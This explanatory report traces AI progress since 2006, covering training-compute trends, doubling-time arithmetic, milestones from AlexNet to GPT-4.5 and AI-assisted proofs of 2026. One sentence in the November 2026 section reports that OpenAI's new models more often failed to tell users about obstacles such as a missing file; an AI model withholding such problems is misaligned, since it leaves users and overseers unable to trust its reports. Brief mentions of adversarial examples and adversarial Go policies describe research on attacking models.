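# How fast artificial intelligence has progressed since 2006, and whether any field has moved as fast

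## What does "fast progress" mean, and why start in 2006?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as reading handwriting, translating a letter or playing chess. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, using several different methods. One of these, the neural network, fell out of favour in the late 1990s, came back around 2006 and now underlies most of the field's best-known systems. Many people call the progress since then extraordinarily fast, and some call it the fastest in the history of technology. Both claims depend on what one measures, the starting date and the comparison chosen.

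### The basic terms

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple adjustable units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a setting called a weight, adds up the products and passes a result to the layer above. Training sets the weights automatically. A procedure repeatedly runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Backpropagation is the usual way to find that direction. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, though researchers have never agreed on how many layers that requires.

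A trained network is called a model, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. It stops being a frontier model once enough better ones appear.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses training compute as a proxy for progress in the field because it is the easiest ingredient of that progress to quantify. Its growth is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often state the law more loosely, as a doubling of computer performance over the same period.

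A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. MNIST, an old and simple benchmark, has 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Everyone uses the same images, so researchers can compare a score from 2003 with one from 2010. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. For example, if a program misreads only 40 of the 10,000 test digits, a later program can correctly read at most 40 more.

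### Doubling times and annual factors

When a quantity grows by the same proportion in every period, either of two numbers describes its speed. The doubling time is the time in which the quantity doubles, and the annual factor is how many times larger it becomes in a year. If D is the doubling time in months, a year contains 12/D doublings, and so

annual factor = 2^(12/D)

For Moore's law, D is 24. A year is therefore half a doubling period, so the yearly growth factor is 2 to the power of one half, or about 1.4. The other two rows below use doubling times that researchers have reported for AI training compute.

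| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Annual factor | Growth if it lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.5 | about 1.4 | 32 times |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | about 1 million times |
| 3.4 months | about 3.5 | about 11.5 | about 42 billion times |

The last column shows why a disagreement of a few months about doubling time matters. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 40,000 times as much as one that doubles every 6 months.

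Steady growth of this kind is easy to misread on a chart. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for twenty years, ending just above a million. On an ordinary scale, where equal heights stand for equal amounts, its value in year ten is 1,024, which is about a tenth of one per cent of the final value and too small to see. Half of the increase happens in the last year. Most readers would say that growth took off around year sixteen. But if we redraw the chart four years later, the take-off appears to happen around year twenty, and the curve at year sixteen looks flat.

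On a logarithmic scale equal heights stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), and the same series is a straight line from beginning to end. If Q(t) is the quantity after t months, then

log₂ Q(t) = log₂ Q(0) + t/D

and the slope, 1/D, never changes. Nothing took off in year sixteen.

Acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter, so the line on the logarithmic chart bends upwards. If the doubling time stays constant, AI gains more each year than it did the year before, but it isn't accelerating in this sense. A discontinuity is a jump in performance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate, after which the line may well continue at its old slope.

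### Progress in what, and faster than what

By progress in AI, some people mean growth in the inputs, which include computing power, money, staff, data and better methods. Researchers measure improvements in methods as algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Other people mean abilities, or what the systems can do. Others mean diffusion, the spread of the technology among people and firms. Economists mostly care about the effects on output, wages and jobs. There is no reason to expect all of these to move together. A laboratory can quadruple its training compute and get a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes, and firms can adopt a new tool without producing more.

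Progress in abilities is especially hard to measure, because the answer can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose that one program reads 98.6% of the MNIST test digits correctly and a later one reads 98.75%. Accuracy has risen by only 0.15 percentage points, but mistakes have fallen by 11%, from 140 to 125. Both descriptions are correct, and neither can be compared directly with "four times as much compute every year". A score that cannot pass 100% also has no useful doubling time.

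The claim that AI's speed is unmatched can mean three things. It can mean that AI has moved faster since 2006 than in its own earlier decades. It can mean that AI has improved faster than other technologies, so the evidence must include their measured rates of improvement. Or it can mean that people have adopted AI faster than earlier inventions, which is measured by counting users and firms. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a cheap product that needs no new equipment can reach many people quickly while barely improving.

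### The papers of 2006

The usual reason for starting in 2006 is two papers from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. At the time, networks with many layers were very hard to train. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) attributes this to the vanishing gradient, in which the corrections that backpropagation calculates shrink as they pass back through the layers, so the weights nearest the input hardly change.

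Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a network one layer at a time. The network took in each digit as 784 numbers, one for each pixel in a 28 by 28 image. It had layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units above the pixels, plus ten units for the ten possible labels, with about 1.7 million weights in all. They trained the lowest layer first, without labels, to model the images themselves. For each pixel and each unit, the procedure measured how often the two were on together, first when the network was given a real image and then when it regenerated the image from its own units. It then changed the weight between them in proportion to the difference.

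Next they froze that layer and used its outputs as the data for the layer above, repeating this up the network. They used the labels only at the top. A slower second stage then adjusted the layers to fit one another. Hinton and colleagues also proved that if each layer is trained exactly, adding a layer never lowers a bound on how well the network models the data. They noted that this guarantee does not hold with the shortcut that made the training fast.

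The first stage took a few hours per layer on a 3 GHz processor and left an error rate of 2.49% on the test digits. The second stage and a final round on the full training set cut this to 1.25%, after about a week in total. This was the hard version of the task, which gives the program no information about which pixels lie next to each other. On that version, the support vector machine, a rival method then in favour, had an error rate of 1.4%, and ordinary networks trained with backpropagation had about 1.5%.

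The second paper, Hinton and Salakhutdinov's *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (2006), applied the same layer-by-layer start to a network with a narrow middle. The network had to reproduce its own input, so the few units in the middle had to hold a compressed code for the whole image. On a set of artificial images of curves, it learned to rebuild each 784-pixel image almost perfectly from six numbers. Without the layer-by-layer start, it always produced the average of the training images, however long it trained. On MNIST, the layer-by-layer start followed by ordinary backpropagation gave an error rate of 1.2%.

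Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote that it had been obvious since the 1980s that backpropagation would work well on deep networks of this kind, given fast enough computers, enough data and good enough starting weights. They contributed a way to find such weights.

The 2006 network improved performance only slightly. The 98.6% and 98.75% in the example above are the real scores of the support vector machine and the 2006 network, a difference of fifteen digits out of ten thousand. When Hinton and colleagues trained the finished network for six more weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a wider range than its lead over the support vector machine. Their results table also lists a network from 2003 with an error rate of 0.4%. It was a convolutional network, a design that builds in the knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together, and its makers trained it by backpropagation with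 extra, artificially distorted digits. It had an easier version of the task, but its result shows that good neural networks existed before 2006.

By 2010 the layer-by-layer start had also begun to look unnecessary. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), reports that a deep network set a new MNIST record that year with plain backpropagation and no such start. He attributes this mainly to the computing power of fast graphics chips. He says only that the 2006 work "helped to arouse interest" in deep networks, and his later survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), traces such networks back to 1965. *Deep Learning in Science*, however, states that the current wave of research "officially" began in 2006. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because interest revived in 2006 and the large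 gains in what the systems could do came later.

### How the starting year changes the answer

Two later years would also be good starting points. Training compute began growing faster around 2010, and many histories start with AlexNet, a deep network that won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

Still, 2006 is a useful starting point regardless of the Toronto papers, because it comes before the boom. Starting in 2012 because we know the breakthrough came that year biases the sample toward fast growth, while starting in 2006 includes some slow years too. Researchers also met at Dartmouth College in 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field.

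The measured rate of progress depends on the start year, even when the underlying data are the same. Sevilla and colleagues fitted compute trends to about 120 notable systems and found that compute doubled every 21.3 months up to 2010 and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. Measured from 2010, compute grew about 4.4 times a year. Starting in 2006 and joining the two trend lines end to end adds four slower years, which lengthens the average doubling time to about 6.9 months and lowers the annual growth factor to 3.4. Starting in 1952, where their data begin, gives a doubling time of 14 months and an annual factor of 1.8. Over ten years, growth of 4.4 times a year produces about fifteen times as much compute as growth of 3.4 times a year.

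The choice between 2010 and 2012, by contrast, makes almost no difference. Sevilla and colleagues tried both and got doubling times of 5.6 and 5.7 months, since both years fall after the change of pace. They saw no sudden break in the data at either date and say it is not clear when the deep learning era starts. The uncertainty in the fit is a bigger problem. For ordinary systems since 2010, they give a range of 4.3 to 9.0 months, which corresponds to growth of about 7 to 2.5 times a year.

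Growth estimates are most misleading when they cover short periods. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, writing for the AI company OpenAI, studied 15 systems and found that the computing used to train AI systems doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov then found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Together, these estimates suggest that growth fell abruptly from a factor of 11.5 a year to less than 1.4. Sevilla and colleagues compare the two and attribute the difference to small samples and to fitting a single trend to what they think are two groups, ordinary systems and a few very large ones from big companies. They say they are not confident in this division.

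Much of the apparent slowdown is due to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that played the board game Go. GPT-3, the language model with the largest training run of 2020, used only one and a half times as much compute. Measuring from AlphaGo Zero therefore shows the record growing by half in three years, during a decade when training compute generally doubled about every six months.

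## What could AI systems do at each stage from 2006 to 2026?

In 2006 AI worked in a few narrow products, almost none of which used deep networks. Digital cameras could find faces, but naming other objects in a photograph was much harder. *Beyond Bags of Features* (Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce, 2006) reported a program that correctly labelled 64.6% of the images in a benchmark with 101 kinds of object, from accordions to crocodiles. The images were easy, since most had one large object in the middle. Engineers chose the features that these programs looked for, such as the directions of edges in a small patch, and the learning algorithm only set how much each feature counted.

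In 2006, dictation software worked tolerably for one speaker with a good microphone, but badly for two people chatting on the telephone. Google opened a statistical translation service that April, starting with Arabic and English. It used large collections of translated documents to estimate which phrases usually correspond. Readers could get the gist of a news story, but long sentences often came out scrambled. Computers were much stronger at chess, and in December the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by searching through millions of positions. The same approach failed at Go, which has far more possible moves, and good amateurs still beat the best programs.

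### Graphics chips, speech and AlexNet

Deep networks needed far more computing power than researchers had expected. Jeffrey Dean, later a Google engineer, wrote a student thesis in 1990 on training a single network with 64 processors at once, which he believed would be enough for interesting problems. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) estimates that these problems actually needed about a million times the power of a 1990 computer, a level that machines reached around 2008.

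Graphics chips, designed for video games, supplied much of the computing power. They apply the same simple operation to many numbers at once, and a neural network's computation consists almost entirely of such operations. In *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained a network of the type that Hinton's group had introduced in 2006, but with 100 million weights, about sixty times as many. The network had no new ability, but training took about a day instead of several weeks, so researchers could test ideas faster. Dean gives their largest speed-up as 72.6 times.

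Speech recognition benefited first. From 2009, Hinton's students used deep networks to guess which speech sound each short slice of audio contained, and kept the rest of the older recogniser design. Seide, Li and Yu of Microsoft applied this method to casual telephone conversations in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), and cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. Google put a similar recogniser into Android phones in 2012.

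AlexNet did the same for vision. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which supplied 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's top five guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would also have won.

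AlexNet was a convolutional network with eight layers and 60 million weights. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole image, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere. Krizhevsky trained each network for five or six days on two $500 graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. He used ordinary backpropagation, without first training the layers one at a time as in the 2006 method. Two newer techniques helped. Each unit passed on positive sums unchanged and turned negative ones into zero, which kept the corrections from shrinking so much as they passed back through the layers. The training procedure also switched off half the units in some layers at random, so that none could rely too heavily on the others.

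The result was less isolated than it is often described. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had trained a fairly similar network on graphics chips in 2011 and won four image contests with it before AlexNet appeared. AlexNet could only label pictures, and it sometimes did so for odd reasons. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changing a photograph of a school bus by amounts too small for a person to notice could make AlexNet label it an ostrich.

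### Games, translation and deeper networks

In reinforcement learning a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, applied it to 49 Atari video games in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). A convolutional network took in the pixels on the screen and estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each move, training shifted that estimate towards

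r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On 29 games the program scored more than 75% of what a professional tester did. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must complete a long series of moves before earning any points. It also had to start from nothing on every game, with about 38 days' worth of play each time.

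Neural translation came from two 2014 papers. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used one network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and another to turn that list into a sentence in the second language. Both networks were LSTMs, a 1997 design that processes words in order and can be trained to retain information over long stretches. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention, which let the second network refer back to the original words and give more weight to those most relevant to the next word. Google adopted both ideas in 2016 and reported that human raters found about 60% fewer errors than in its phrase-based system's translations of simple, isolated sentences. The new system still translated each sentence separately, so it could lose track of whom a pronoun such as "she" referred to.

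Image networks were meanwhile getting deeper, but beyond a certain depth, extra layers increased errors. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on its own training images. In their design, ResNet, each block of layers calculates a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on F(x) + x. If no correction is useful, F(x) can be zero and the block passes on x unchanged. They trained a 152-layer network this way, and combining several ResNets cut the ImageNet error rate to 3.57%. One person who had practised on the same task got 5.1% wrong, partly because he had trouble telling similar dog breeds apart, so the comparison is weak evidence about eyesight in general.

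DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. One network learned to suggest plausible moves from 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned from such self-play games to estimate who was winning. A search procedure from 2006 used both networks to look ahead only along promising lines. AlphaGo could only play Go, and it had weaknesses even at that. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, a later program of the same kind. The opponent won over 97% of its games against KataGo despite playing badly by normal standards, and a human amateur learned to use the same strategy.

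Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They dropped the LSTM's word-by-word reading and kept only attention. Each word i produces three lists of numbers, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and its new representation is a weighted average over all the words:

new representation of word i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

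Here d is the length of the key, and the weights for each word add up to one. A word therefore draws most on the words whose keys match its query. In training, a graphics chip can do this for every word at once, while an LSTM has to process the words in order. The Transformer set new records in translation after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Its main weakness was the amount of computation needed for long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons.

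### Language models and proteins

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in ordinary text. GPT-3 was a Transformer with 175 billion weights that OpenAI trained on about 300 billion words and word pieces. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. Earlier systems needed separate training for each task. GPT-3's performance was uneven, and it got about 80% of three-digit additions right but only about 10% of five-digit ones.

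AlphaFold 2, also from 2020, predicted the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It won a blind contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. DeepMind built the system using attention and trained it on about 170,000 known structures that biologists had collected over fifty years. AlphaFold 2 did worse on proteins with few known relatives, and it gave one fixed shape for molecules that often move.

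OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a smaller technical advance than its reception suggests. People ranked a language model's answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to produce answers with higher predicted rankings. OpenAI had reported earlier that year that people preferred a model tuned this way to GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights. The tuning made the model much easier to use, and millions of people tried it. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods so fluently that the programmers' site Stack Overflow banned its answers within a week.

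GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and could take in images as well as text. OpenAI said that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top tenth of candidates. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that those candidates included many people retaking the exam after failing. He estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile of a more typical group overall, and at about the 48th on the essays. GPT-4 still did much better than its predecessor, which had scored in the bottom tenth by OpenAI's measure.

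### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an ordinary model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. DeepSeek gave a model problems with known answers and rewarded it for correct final answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

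This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Business decisions can't be checked as quickly. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost.

Claude was working there as an agent, which is a model that repeatedly runs a command or sends a message, reads the result and chooses the next action. By the autumn of 2026, agents could do specialist work in computer security. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra could, with suitable tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them with nobody guiding each step. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a related model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws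 in the Firefox browser.

Newer models arrived in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, three Google models to the following nine days, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to 17 November. It is hard to tell from the launches alone how much better these models are. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose and published all of the performance figures in its announcement. OpenAI admitted that on two tests its new models more often failed to tell the user about an obstacle, such as a missing file.

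### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, AI systems produced results on three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. All three results rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each line follows from the rules of logic and from earlier lines. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written several independent versions of the kernel so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. People still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the one mathematicians meant, because Lean cannot check that.

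On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time if an outside force pushes it. The official problem allows such a force, and the Clay Institute said the question had "apparently been settled". But a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the proof's Lean code does not match the written paper. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution.

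OpenAI's next claim, on 26 October, concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet published.

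The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Volunteers compiled the code, compared its statement with an existing version that experts had vetted, and ran several independent proof checkers. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof.

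Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of joint work on the proof, in which Alpöge steered the search and Claude proposed and developed arguments, doing more and more towards the end. Nobody has read the whole proof. Alpöge says in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he published it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". A rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, was still under review in late November.

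On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force. This result is less well supported for now. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not released a data file others need to check a key step.

### Invention or scale?

Most of the methods in this chronology are older than 2006.

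| Method | Early version | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by self-play | 1950s | AlphaGo |
| Backpropagation | 1970, applied to neural networks in the 1980s | every network described here |
| Convolutional network | 1980, trained by backpropagation in 1989 | AlexNet, ResNet, Atari play |
| Q-learning, the rule in the Atari program | 1989 | Atari play |
| LSTM | 1997 | neural translation |
| Predicting the next word with a neural network | by 2003 | GPT-3 |

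AlexNet is the clearest case. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998, had essentially the same design but only about 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many. It mainly lacked data and computing power. Something similar may be true of the Yang–Mills proof, which builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that with ten Balabans the problem would have been solved by the 1990s.

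Progress came from new techniques as well as scale. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a convolutional network from 1989, which had taken three days to train, and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. It misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. He then added techniques developed since 1989, keeping the data and the size of the network almost the same, and the errors fell to 32. Attention, the Transformer and ResNet's shortcuts were inventions too, and nobody could have built GPT-3 at an affordable cost by enlarging an LSTM.

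On balance, researchers in this period made faster progress in getting known methods to work on a large scale than in finding new principles. The two overlap somewhat, because a network a thousand times larger usually fails to train until someone finds several small fixes.

### Where progress lagged

Robots have improved much more slowly than programs that handle text. Dean contrasts factories, where engineers control the surroundings, with kitchens and offices, where objects slip, break and turn up in unexpected places. The contrast still held in late 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS. That is good for one repeated task, but a robot that succeeded at 96% of steps and could not recover from a mistake would finish a twenty-step household chore only 44% of the time. At the end of 2025,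 the winner of BEHAVIOR, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, scored about 26%, and that score included credit for partly finished tasks.

Driverless cars took fifteen years to get from a convincing demonstration to a public service. In 2005 five vehicles drove themselves along a 132-mile desert course with no ordinary traffic. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering the general public rides without a safety driver in one part of the Phoenix area. By mid-2025 it was operating in five American metropolitan areas. Most driving is easy, but a car must also cope with thousands of rare events. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

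Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* reports that the best model read analog clocks correctly only about half the time, even though such systems could already solve Olympiad problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models that can do the hardest mathematics may still struggle to plan a wedding. That is a guess, but it fits the way developers train these systems, because a program can check a proof millions of times a day but can't quickly check whether wedding guests enjoyed themselves.

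### Why milestones do not measure speed

Counting model launches does not measure the speed of progress. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. But TecAdmin notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a count of product names would count it twice.

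Measuring the time between milestones works no better. About three and a half years passed between AlexNet and AlphaGo's victory, and slightly more between GPT-4 and the Riemann proof. We can't say which interval contained more progress, because there is no common scale for classifying photographs, playing Go, holding a conversation and proving theorems in number theory.

The choice of milestones also depends on what happened afterwards. In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and a list written that year would have put it near the top. IBM then spent a decade trying to turn Watson into a medical business and sold much of it in 2022, so accounts of AI progress now tend to leave Watson out. The attention method of 2014 was a technical improvement in translation, and this section includes it because of what researchers later built on it.

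Press coverage distorts the list further, because a contest against a champion makes a better story than a recogniser that gets 9% more words right, even if far more people use the recogniser. A milestone also usually marks the first success, which can come long before a system works reliably. Driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005, but ordinary passengers could first book a ride without a safety driver in 2020, in Phoenix.

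## How fast have computing power, money and staff grown?

Researchers can use training compute, counted in floating-point operations, to compare AI systems whose tasks have no common unit, such as playing Go and proving theorems. They can also compare systems from different years, because a floating-point operation was the same in 2012 as in 2026. Developers often don't publish the number of operations, so others have to estimate it.

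### Estimating training compute

Amodei and Hernandez set out two methods in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. If the developer has described the network in enough detail, one can count the operations:

training compute = 2 × 3 × A × N × E

Here A is the number of multiply-and-add steps needed to run one example through the network, N is the number of examples and E is the number of passes through the data. The 2 is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The 3 is there because working back through the network to calculate the corrections takes about twice as many operations as running the example forward. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion steps per image and went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which comes to just under 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

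The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed a third for graphics chips. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days on two cards, each rated at 1.58 trillion operations a second. At one-third utilisation, that again gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

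The methods don't always agree this closely. For a Google program that searched for good network designs, counting operations gave 1.9 × 10²¹ and chip time gave 2.8 × 10²¹. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, but some of their estimates are less certain than that. Google's 2016 translation system used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the research version, but went through it once instead of ten times. They therefore multiplied their estimate by about 32, the middle of the plausible range.

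Some developers disclose too little for either method. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, then estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. This is the weakest method, because a developer with better training techniques will seem to have used more compute than it did. The resulting estimates also can't serve as independent evidence that compute raises scores. Developers occasionally release information that helps check an estimate. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from Anthropic that the model was below the 10²⁶-operation class and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

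### The trend from 1952 to 2022

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems. Each had to learn from data, have published experimental results, improve on earlier work and be notable, for example by having over 1,000 citations. They chose papers from 2020 onwards by judgement, because these had not had time to collect citations. They counted only the compute used in the final training run, leaving out failed attempts and smaller trial runs. They then dropped a few systems that used very little compute for their time and fitted straight lines to the rest on a logarithmic scale.

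| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5 |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3 |
| September 2015 to 2022, largest systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3 |

The intervals come from refitting each line 1,000 times on random resamples of the data and multiplying each estimate by a random number between a half and two.

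Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, as one would expect if budgets stayed much the same and researchers bought better machines as they came out. OpenAI found a similar rate between 1959 and 2012, with compute doubling every two years, and the field's booms and busts in funding had little visible effect on that rate.

The trend for the largest systems is much less certain. It starts with AlphaGo in late 2015, when companies began to use roughly a hundred times as much compute as the ordinary trend. Sevilla and colleagues picked out these systems by eye and then set a numerical threshold that selected them. Moving the threshold changes the doubling time only slightly, but there are only sixteen systems, so the slower growth may be noise. If it was real, the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the difficulty of splitting one model across thousands of chips are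 plausible causes. Companies may also have kept some of their largest models secret.

Computing power grew at similar rates in the two fields with the most data, doubling every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language from 2009 to 2022. The estimate for game-playing systems is too uncertain to rule out a decline.

### Why the estimates disagree

The 3.4-month doubling time that Amodei and Hernandez found is mostly a result of the period they studied. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months for 31 systems in their own dataset from almost the same years, September 2012 to December 2017. For the following four years, they found 4.5 months.

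A single trend line through both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either period alone. The combined line is flatter because the early line ends in December 2017 at about 10²¹ operations, while the later line starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. This drop probably comes from more modest systems in the later sample, since nobody cut their training runs by that much at the time.

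In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov got his much slower rate for 2018 to 2020 by comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used over 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, but by his figures it used only slightly more.

However, AlphaGo Zero's compute is now in doubt. The 2018 analysis put it at 300,000 times AlexNet's, or about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 1/200 as much. If the lower figure is right, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and growth did not stall between them.

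Compute still grew very fast before 2017. Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 months over four years, although that estimate includes the rough multiplier of 32. From that system to GPT-3, compute grew 47-fold in 44 months, a doubling time of about eight months. So growth in the compute used by the largest systems probably did slow after 2016, but by much less than Lyzhov's comparison suggests.

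### From AlexNet to Grok 4

Epoch AI has since fitted a trend to 428 notable models published from 2010 to September 2025. It shows growth of 4.7 times a year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), though the chart's headline gives 4.4. For frontier language models alone, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
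|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 450 million |
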